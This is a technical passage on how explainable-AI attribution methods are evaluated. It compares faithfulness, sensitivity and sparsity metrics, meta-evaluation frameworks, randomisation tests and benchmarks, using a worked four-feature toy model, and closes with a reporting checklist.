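Someone who wants a particular method to win can exploit the metric's settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat this as an attack on the evaluation. For a chosen method $m$ with explanation $e_m$, the attacker looks for the setting $s$ that maximizes

$$F(e_m; s) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}; s)$$

where $F$ is the faithfulness score, with higher as better, and $s$ must be a setting that other researchers would accept. They give an example with handwritten digits, where the only change is from noise to blurring as the replacement for removed pixels. Lower scores are better here:

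| | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP goes from last to first when noise is replaced with blurring. With the signs reversed so that higher is better, LRP scores 18.98 with noise and 28.52 with blurring, while the plain gradient scores 28.90 and 21.22. Supporters of LRP would therefore choose blurring, and supporters of the plain gradient would choose noise. Both choices are common in published work, and a reader who saw only one set of results would have no reason to suspect that the ranking depends on the choice.

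Wickstrøm and colleagues discuss four settings: the replacement, the number of pixels removed at a time, the way of reducing the curve to one number, and the normalization of the attributions. Even three acceptable options for each would give 81 versions of the test.

As a remedy, they propose Mean Resilience Rank, which averages each method's rank across many settings. In the example, the average of the two ranks is 1.5 for the plain gradient, 2 for LRP and 2.5 for KernelSHAP. This makes it harder to manipulate the ranking by choosing one convenient setting, though an attacker can still choose which settings to average. The average also gives every setting the same weight, even if some suit the model much better than others.

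Averaging results across metrics can also hide a difference that has an explanation. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) scored eight methods on ImageNet photographs. With a uniform fill, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score on ResNet-50 (0.059), but it came seventh on ROAD (0.292), which fills gaps from the neighbouring pixels. Lower is better for both scores. This reversal is roughly what we would expect, because Integrated Gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels, which are easy to fill in from their neighbours. An average rank of 4 would be less informative than the two separate results.

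### Damaging an explanation or a model by a known amount

Random explanations are so bad that even a crude metric may detect them. A stricter check is to damage a good explanation in steps and see whether the score gets worse each time. We can do this with A by moving its four values to the wrong features:

| | Deletion area (low) | Infidelity on single removals (low) | Entropy (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
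| A (4, 2, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| First two values swapped (2, 4, 1, 1) | 3 | 2.5 | 1.21 |
| Order reversed (1, 1, 2, 4) | 4.75 | 3.5 | 1.21 |

Deletion and infidelity scores track how much an explanation has been damaged, but entropy can't because it doesn't depend on which feature has which value. With a real network, we can't be certain that the starting explanation is good, but adding noise to it should make it worse on average. The F-Fidelity study used this method to show that ROAR almost always ranked the noisiest Grad-CAM heatmaps best.

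Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test a metric by disturbing the input or the network instead of the explanation. In their framework, MetaQuantus, a metric's scores should hardly change under noise too slight to change the predicted class, and should change a lot under a disturbance strong enough to change it. To disturb an image, they add random values of at most 0.001 in size for slight noise, or between 0 and 1 for a strong disturbance. To disturb the network, they multiply each weight by a random number that stays close to 1 for slight noise, or varies widely around 1 for a strong disturbance.

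The overall score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1. Two come from a statistical test of whether a metric's scores differ before and after the disturbance. The other two are the share of ranks that stay the same under slight noise and the share of scores that get worse under strong disturbance. The table gives some of the results for ImageNet, with ranges covering the input test and the weights test:

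| Metric | Overall | Ranks kept under slight noise | Scores worse after strong disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.02–0.45 |
| Gini index | 0.636 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.40–0.65 |
| Entropy | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.12–0.23 |

On single images, faithfulness correlation's ranking of the three attribution methods after slight noise was no closer to the original than a random ranking, which would keep a third of the ranks the same by chance. Entropy kept its ranking perfectly, but only 12% to 23% of its scores got worse after strong disturbance. This low rate isn't necessarily a defect, because a ruined network can still produce a concentrated heatmap.

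The overall score is harder to interpret. The part for slight noise is the average p-value of the statistical test, where a high value means no detectable change. If scores differ only by chance, p-values average 0.5, not 1, so even a very good metric is unlikely to score above about 0.875 overall. The test also responds to both the size of a change and its consistency, so noise that raised the entropy of every heatmap by a tiny amount would count heavily against entropy as a metric.

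Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric needn't be valid. Suppose a "metric" ignored the explanation and returned the network's probability for the original class. Slight noise would barely change this value, strong disturbance would usually lower it, and all the explanation methods would stay tied. The metric would probably score close to 0.875 on MetaQuantus, well above every real metric in the table. MetaQuantus can therefore expose an erratic metric like faithfulness correlation, but a high score is little evidence that a metric measures faithfulness.

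### The randomised-weights check and the dispute about it

Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 test with random weights also damages the network, but it evaluates the attribution method, not the metric. The evaluator randomizes the network layer by layer, often starting from the output, and recalculates the heatmap after each step. Dembinsky and colleagues note that in the companion test with shuffled labels, the evaluator can shuffle all the labels or only some. Common measures of heatmap similarity include rank correlation and SSIM, an index of how alike two images look.

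Researchers soon objected to the randomised-weights test. Hedström and colleagues list four papers from 2018 to 2022 that found other factors affecting the outcome. Wickstrøm and colleagues cite evidence that the outcome depends on the normalization, the order of the layers and the similarity measure.

The four-feature model shows the effect of one such choice, whether to keep the signs of the attributions or use their absolute values. Suppose random weights turn the model into $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2x_3x_4$. The Shapley values change from (4, 2, 1, 1) to (1, 3, −1, −1), and both sets are correct for their own model. Their rank correlation is 0.78 with signs and 0.27 with absolute values, so an evaluator who kept the signs might wrongly fail the Shapley values for changing too little.

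A real network raises a similar problem. When only the last few layers are random, the earlier ones still detect the edges and textures they learned, so a faithful heatmap may well keep some of its original shape. Binder and colleagues (2022) criticized this top-down version of the test in particular. It's hard to set a pass mark for the test without knowing how much a faithful heatmap should change at each step.

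The opposite mistake is easier to demonstrate. Stassin and colleagues' random heatmap did well on the test because it changes on every run, whether or not the network's weights change. A method that produces noisy heatmaps could gain some of the same advantage. Running each method twice on the unchanged network would identify a purely random method, but not one whose meaningless heatmaps change only when the weights do.

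So passing the test is weak evidence for a method. Failing it is more informative, at least when the whole network is random and the heatmap stays nearly identical under several similarity measures. Gevaert and colleagues treat the test as pass or fail and leave it out of their numerical comparison, which seems right. In their July 2026 reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey still ask for at least one of the two randomization tests, and they warn that a method largely insensitive to the weights shouldn't be the only support for strong claims about a model's reasoning.

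### Models with known answers

The most direct check is to use a model whose correct attribution we know. For a linear model such as $f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, with an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, the correct attribution is (4, 2, 1), whether it means shares of the score or the effects of single removals. A faithfulness metric that ranks (1, 2, 4) above it is wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that future work use linear regression for this purpose. But linear models lack the interactions that cause many of the difficulties with faithfulness metrics. Once the model includes an interacting pair like features 3 and 4, the evaluator has to decide what the attribution means before there is a correct answer to compare with.

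Researchers can construct image datasets so that they know which parts of each image a network should rely on. Gevaert and colleagues describe a benchmark by Yang and Kim (2019), who pasted objects into background scenes and trained networks to classify either the object or the scene. The pasted object should get high attributions when the network classifies objects and low ones when it classifies scenes. However, Hedström and colleagues point out that a network may not rely on the parts the researchers expect. A network trained to classify scenes might still use the objects if some of them appear more often in certain scenes. The evaluator can check this by swapping the object and seeing whether the prediction changes.

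*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) describes a method that requires no special model training. It arranges four photographs in a square, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the two from the explained class. If those two receive 6 units of positive attribution and the others receive 2, the score is 0.75. A heatmap with no information scores about 0.5.

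They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which with ResNet-50 was 0.88 for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. These values are much higher than those Tomsett and colleagues found for removal metrics, but the two studies used different methods and networks. With the smaller network VGG-11, alpha stayed below 0.6. The score assumes that the network finds evidence for a class mainly in photographs of that class. This assumption fails for classes that look alike, such as the two breeds of Swiss mountain dog that Fresz and colleagues used as a hard case. They acknowledge that a heatmap that marked a single pixel could get a perfect score.

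Results from models built to have known answers may not apply to real ones. Tomsett and colleagues began with generated images and models simple enough to have known answers, but the results were a poor guide to how the metrics behaved on more complex models and data. Vandersmissen and Oramas likewise chose ordinary photographs because synthetic datasets offer few guarantees about realistic settings. This doubt is a good reason not to trust a metric just because it works on a toy model, but a much weaker excuse for a metric that fails on one, where the answer is obvious.

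A newer approach changes a real model in a known way. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) keeps diagnosticity but uses edited models instead of random explanations, so it can also cover explanations written in ordinary language. Suppose a model answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher. The explanation that she is a singer is faithful only if the answer depends on that fact. If an edit replaces the fact with another profession, the evaluator knows which of two explanations should fit the edited model. Both explanations can be fluent and plausible, so this is a harder test than telling an explanation from noise. The test relies on the edit working as intended, so the evaluator has to confirm that the model's answer depends on the new fact.

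## Combining the three families and reporting the result

When an evaluation covers all three families, a different attribution often scores best in each, as happens with the five attributions of the four-feature model. The table gives each attribution two faithfulness scores, one input-sensitivity score and one sparsity score, and lower is better in every column. For sensitivity, we treat B and E as rules that assign the model's whole score to feature 1 or feature 4 at every input, so they change as fast as the model's score does.

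| | Deletion area | Infidelity on single removals | Local Lipschitz estimate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 2, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.21 |
| B (8, 0, 0, 0) | 2.67 | 7 | 5.3 | 0 |
| C (2, 2, 2, 2) | 3.58 | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| D (4, 2, 2, 2) | 2.67 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
| E (0, 0, 0, 8) | 4 | 15 | 5.3 | 0 |

A is best on deletion and D on infidelity, C is the most stable, and B and E tie for the sparsest. (D's sensitivity of 4 is for the single-removal drops. The gradient, which has the same values at this input, gets 2.)

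### An average can put an uninformative explanation first

The obvious way to get a single winner is to rescale each column so that the best score is 1 and the worst is 0, then average one score from each family. With equal weights, the results are (higher is better):

| | Using deletion for faithfulness | Using infidelity for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.64 |
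| D | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.33 |

B ranks first under the first average, even though it leaves out half of the score. C, which is the same for every input and every model, ranks first under the second. D is exact for single removals but ranks fourth under both averages.

The average lets a good score in one family make up for a bad score in another, and a method can easily get a perfect score on stability or sparsity without using the model. Changing the weights in the average doesn't help much. In the second column, D overtakes C only if faithfulness gets more than 84% of the weight.

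Rescaling can also make a method's rank depend on which other methods are in the comparison. E has by far the worst infidelity, so it sets the bottom of that scale and makes B's 7 look moderate. If we leave E out, B drops from second place to last.

### How much real metrics disagree

The same pattern turns up on real data. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, scored attribution methods on about 50 tabular datasets. These are some of their results for a neural network trained on a dataset of diamonds with nine features:

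| | Faithfulness correlation (high) | Infidelity (low) | Sensitivity × 100 (low) | Sparseness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.884 | 0.102 | 0.068 | 0.479 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.465 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.101 | 0.076 | 0.790 |
| Plain gradient | 0.302 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.442 |

Shapley sampling scores best on faithfulness correlation, the plain gradient on stability, and LIME on sparsity. The plain gradient also has the lowest infidelity, despite its very poor faithfulness correlation. However, the infidelity scores differ by about as much as they vary between runs (a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.004), so the gradient's lead may be noise and the two faithfulness metrics may not conflict.

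LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, is the largest attempt to measure how common such conflicts are. It applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D volumes and point clouds, with three datasets and three network architectures for each data type. Eleven of the metrics test faithfulness, six test input sensitivity and three test sparsity. Some methods don't work with every network (attention maps need a transformer, for example), which leaves 378 combinations of method, dataset and network, or 7,560 when combined with the 20 metrics.

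Klein and colleagues turn the scores into rankings as follows:

1. For each metric, dataset and network, take the median of a method's standardized scores.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks.
3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. For each family, report the mean, median and standard deviation of a method's ranks.

The standard deviation is the most useful part because it shows when the metrics behind a mean rank disagree. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked 1st on the local Lipschitz estimate and on max-sensitivity, but between 11th and 13th on the other four sensitivity metrics. Its mean rank was 8.3, which isn't close to its rank on any of the six. The standard deviation was 5.2, slightly more than the value of about 4.9 expected for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17.

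Klein and colleagues tested agreement with a one-sided Levene's test, which checks whether a method's ranks vary significantly less than random ranks would. The metrics for images passed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), but in a large majority for Expected Gradients, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP.

The 27% figure is bad, but the metrics didn't necessarily conflict in the other 73% of cases, because a test on only three to eleven ranks can easily miss real agreement. The significance level was 10%, however, so roughly one case in ten would pass by luck. Metrics can also agree that a method is poor, as they mostly did for KernelSHAP, whose mean rank on images was between 14 and 15 in all three families.

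Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, as a first choice. They say it consistently ranks among the top methods on faithfulness and robustness. Their own table supports this for images and volumes, but not for point clouds:

| Mean rank of Expected Gradients | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Sparsity | Expected by chance |
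|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (17 methods) | under 6 | 4.2 | 17 | 9 |
| Volumes (17 methods) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 9 |
| Point clouds (14 methods) | 8.0 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

On images it was also the least sparse method on all three sparsity metrics. LRP ranked first on all three but had a mean faithfulness rank of about 12.5. An overall average would treat the two methods as having opposite strengths, even though the sparsity metrics ignore which pixels are adjacent and LRP seems to be sparse because it leaves out pixels that matter.

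Klein and colleagues found that method rankings carried over fairly well between datasets and networks, but not between kinds of data. LIME had the worst mean faithfulness rank on images and the best on point clouds, which have fewer features.

The results for volumes suggest some caution about mean ranks. Three faithfulness metrics (faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation) produced identical rankings of the 17 methods, and most of the ranks follow the order in which the table lists the methods. I would expect this if the scores were tied and the program broke ties by position, not if the metrics really agreed. Without these three metrics, the mean faithfulness rank of Expected Gradients on volumes improves from 7.0 to 5.5.

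LATEC also has no random control, so it can't show whether the top-ranked method is good or only better than the other 16.

### Disagreement within faithfulness

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three faithfulness metrics on tabular data. They explained each classifier with three attribution methods and four kinds of baseline, added random explanations, and ranked the results by each metric:

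- PGI, the change in the prediction when noise is added to the top features.
- The area under an ablation curve, which tracks the model's performance as features are perturbed in order of importance.
- Bottleneck distance, which compares the geometric shape of one method's whole set of explanations with the shapes of the other methods' sets.

They found little consensus across their five datasets. They also ran a test on synthetic data, using a logistic regression for which the correct explanations were known, and assigned a growing share of those explanations to the wrong inputs. Only the ablation score worsened steadily throughout. Bottleneck distance didn't worsen steadily until half of the explanations were wrong, and PGI moved up and down.

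Barr and colleagues point out that bottleneck distance doesn't directly measure whether an explanation is good. It ranks explanations by how closely they resemble the others, so if most of the candidates are bad, the top-ranked one will probably be bad too. Its disagreement with the other two metrics therefore isn't very worrying. The disagreement between PGI and ablation is more of a problem, because both perturb the top-ranked features.

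PGI's rankings changed with its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, Integrated Gradients scored best with one baseline when up to 11 features were perturbed, with another for 12 to 41, and with a third for more than 41. When the perturbation was Gaussian noise, random explanations scored better than one of the real ones.

By 2026, agreement between faithfulness metrics had improved somewhat, at least where researchers had matched the metrics' settings. DocXEval, by Saifullah and colleagues, tested 13 methods on four models and eight document datasets. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two similar metrics produced strongly correlated rankings. Infidelity and a yes-or-no test of monotonicity correlated with none of the other faithfulness metrics, but their scores hardly distinguished between methods. The monotonicity test returns 0 if the curve has even one step in the wrong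 direction, which happened most of the time. Infidelity, in a version that adds noise, gave almost the same score to every method except the two based on attention.

Some of the agreement arises because the removal metrics all used the same feature groups and replacement values. This fits Shanklin and colleagues' view that metrics diverge when they test different claims. The agreement doesn't show that the shared settings were right.

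The families still ranked methods differently in DocXEval. Attention Rollout ranked first on robustness but was one of the two worst methods on sparsity. The benchmark also did not confirm LATEC's ranking of methods. Occlusion was the best method overall on DocXEval's documents, but its mean faithfulness rank on LATEC's images was about 9.3 out of 17, which is no better than chance.

### Ranks, thresholds and trade-off curves

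Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the rescaling problem. With deletion as the faithfulness metric, the mean ranks of the five attributions are 2.17 for A, 2.83 for B, 3 for D, 3.33 for C and 3.67 for E. This order is more sensible than the one either weighted average produced, but ranks ignore how large the differences are. They also depend on which attributions are compared. B and D tie when compared alone, but adding A moves B ahead, because A comes between them on entropy and ties with D on sensitivity.

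Averaging across metrics implicitly gives more weight to families with more metrics. Averaging all 20 of LATEC's ranks, for example, would give faithfulness 55% of the weight and sparsity 15%, simply because researchers have invented more faithfulness metrics. LATEC avoids this by reporting each family separately.

A difference in mean rank can also be noise. Saifullah and colleagues first use a Friedman test to check whether the methods differ on a metric, then compare them in pairs with a correction for the number of comparisons. On several metrics, methods with very different mean ranks were statistically indistinguishable. Wickstrøm and colleagues' average over many metric settings, described earlier, guards against a convenient choice of settings but not against mistaking noise for a difference between methods.

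Sithakoul and colleagues count how often each method ranks first. With neural networks, Shapley sampling ranked first on more than 59% of datasets for each of four faithfulness metrics. A count of first places is easy to understand, but a method that always comes a close second gets zero, so they also count first and second places together.

For most purposes, it is better to set a minimum level of faithfulness, based on a control, and compare only the explanations that reach it. If we require a better deletion area than a random order gets (3.58), A, B and D pass, while C and E, which nobody should use, fail.

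But B then wins on sparsity, because deletion checks only the order of the features. If people will also read the values, the threshold has to cover them too. Suppose we also require an infidelity of at most half of C's, which is 0.5. B fails, D passes easily and A exactly meets the limit. The rule then compares A and D only on sparsity, so A wins even though D has no error. An evaluator should therefore publish the faithfulness scores along with the list of candidates that passed, and check whether a slightly different threshold would change the list.

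Klotz and colleagues instead test each metric's reliability with MetaQuantus and use only the most reliable ones to choose an explanation method. This removes erratic metrics, but it could also remove the faithfulness metrics, which were less stable than the robustness and randomization metrics in their study of satellite and aerial images. The evaluator might then have no metric that checks whether the highlighted features affect the prediction.

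With a trade-off curve, the evaluator doesn't have to choose weights or a threshold. The evaluator plots the scores against each other and drops any explanation if another is better on at least one score and at least as good on the rest. With deletion, sensitivity and entropy, B eliminates E and A eliminates D, which leaves A, B and C. With infidelity in place of deletion, D is no longer eliminated. C remains in both cases because none of the other four matches its perfect stability. The curve is a good way to show what a method gives up for stability or sparsity, as long as the plot also marks how faithful a control is.

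### Explanations optimised for the metrics

Once evaluators agree on a way to combine scores, someone can optimise for it. Decker and colleagues do this openly with the optimised averages described earlier. If the weights $\omega_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, the combination $a^\omega$ of the explanations $a^1, \ldots, a^k$ satisfies

$$\text{INFD}(a^\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\text{INFD}(a^i) - \sum_i \omega_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(I^\top (a^i - a^\omega)\right)^2\right]$$

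The last term can't be negative, so combining explanations never gives a worse score than the weighted average of their separate scores. The more the explanations' predictions differ, the more the combination improves on that average.

For example, A and D each have an infidelity of 0.67 when we remove two features at a time. Their average, (4, 2, 1.5, 1.5), predicts the effects of these removals better, with an infidelity of 0.33. But the average is harder to interpret than A or D. Its 1.5 for feature 3 is halfway between the feature's share of the score, which is 1, and the effect of removing it, which is 2.

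The same procedure can optimise a weighted sum of infidelity and sensitivity, and changing the weights gives a trade-off curve. On MobileNetV2, a small image network, optimising for both gave up little stability. Decker and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 0.536 in that case, compared with 0.505 when they optimised only for stability and 0.792 when they optimised only for infidelity.

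Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce heatmaps that do well on insertion and deletion. Their method, Ra-NEM, keeps the $k$ pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, with $k$ chosen at random, and replaces the rest. It rewards the explaining network if the classifier still gives its original class a high probability. Since $k$ ranges from one pixel to the whole image, this amounts to optimising the area under the insertion curve.

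They compared it with eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Faithfulness here is the insertion area minus the deletion area:

| | Faithfulness (high) | Average sensitivity (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.152 |
| Information Bottleneck Attribution | 0.455 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 |

Ra-NEM was the most faithful method on three of the four classifiers and ranked fifth on VGG16. Information Bottleneck Attribution was tested on only three of the four.

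The faithfulness result is what Ra-NEM's training should produce. Møller and colleagues try to show that the result generalizes by repeating the test on one classifier with zeros, blurring and noise as replacements. Ra-NEM scores best each time, but its training used all three. A replacement not used in training, such as inpainting, would have been a better test. They also report that Ra-NEM needs to remove the smallest share of the image to change the predicted class, but that test also replaces the removed pixels with zeros.

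The low sensitivity is more interesting, because Ra-NEM wasn't trained for it. It could still come from a network that has learned to draw smooth outlines around objects. Møller and colleagues argue against this by showing that the heatmaps had almost no correlation with the original ones after they randomized the classifier's weights. I don't find this convincing, because Ra-NEM's explaining network takes the classifier's internal values as input, not the image, so random weights scramble its input. The heatmap would change even if the network had only learned to outline objects.

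Even so, Ra-NEM is very fast, and a ranking that finds the pixels a classifier needs is useful. Møller and colleagues say clearly that its values only rank the pixels and don't measure their effects. But anyone reporting results for an optimised method should say which faithfulness tests used perturbations the method wasn't trained on.

### What to report

Many of the disagreements above are impossible to interpret without the settings. Sarpong and Commey trace attributions back to five choices:

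- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients
- the distribution of perturbations, for methods such as LIME
- the conservation rule, which determines what quantity methods such as LRP pass back through the network

In their ten-item checklist, they ask researchers to state these choices whenever reporting or relying on attributions. Evaluators also have to state the further choices they make when testing the attributions. For example, if the attribution used zeros as its baseline and the deletion test used blurring, they have to report both rather than just "baseline: zero".

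The datasets belong in the report as well, because a score on one dataset may be a poor guide to scores on another. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* compared three methods on 32 datasets and concluded that explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features, not on how well the model predicted.

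The table lists what a report should state. The last column gives example entries for a comparison of A and D, where the question is how removing one feature changes the score. We recalculate both attributions for each of the 16 binary inputs.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What a reader may conclude from the values | Each value is the drop in score when that feature alone is set to 0 |
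| Output | Logit, probability or log-odds, and for which class | The raw score $f(x)$; there are no classes |
| Feature unit | Pixels, patches, words or groups | Four single features, with 3 and 4 kept separate |
| Baseline | The value used by the attribution and by the test, and why | 0 for both, because 0 means "absent" in this model |
| Inputs | Which ones, how many and how they were chosen | All 16 combinations of 0 and 1 |
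| Perturbations | What is removed, in what order or amounts | Every single feature, one at a time |
| Radius | The size of the input changes, the distance measure and the neighbours discarded | Very small changes around (1, 1, 1, 1), Euclidean distance, none discarded |
| Normalisation | Rescaling, absolute values, treatment of ties | None; values are in points of the score |
| Controls | Scores of explanations with no information | C, and D's values in a random order |
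| Uncertainty | Variation between inputs, random seeds and trained models | No sampling error, since all 64 removals are included |
| Formula and software | The exact definition and version | Mean squared error, calculated by hand |

For a real model, the row on uncertainty takes the most work. Sithakoul and colleagues repeat the whole process, including model training, with five random seeds and report the standard deviation. Confidence intervals for the difference between two methods on the same inputs would be even more useful.

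In the example, the mean squared errors over all 16 inputs are:

| D | A | B | C | D in a random order | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6.25 |

On the input (1, 1, 1, 1) alone, C did better than B, with an error of 1 against 7. Over all the inputs it does worse, because it still gives each feature 2 points when that feature is already absent and removing it changes nothing. C is now also no better than D's values in a random order, so we can detect C's failure from the controls without a sparsity or sensitivity score.

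For this claim, the report should recommend D. A gives features 3 and 4 one point too few whenever both are present and is otherwise correct. At (1, 1, 1, 1), A and D have the same local Lipschitz estimate of about 4, and D's entropy is slightly higher (1.33 against 1.21) because removing feature 3 or feature 4 lowers the score by 2 points. If the reader instead wanted to know how the score divides among the features, the first row of the table and the test would both have to change, and A would be the better choice.
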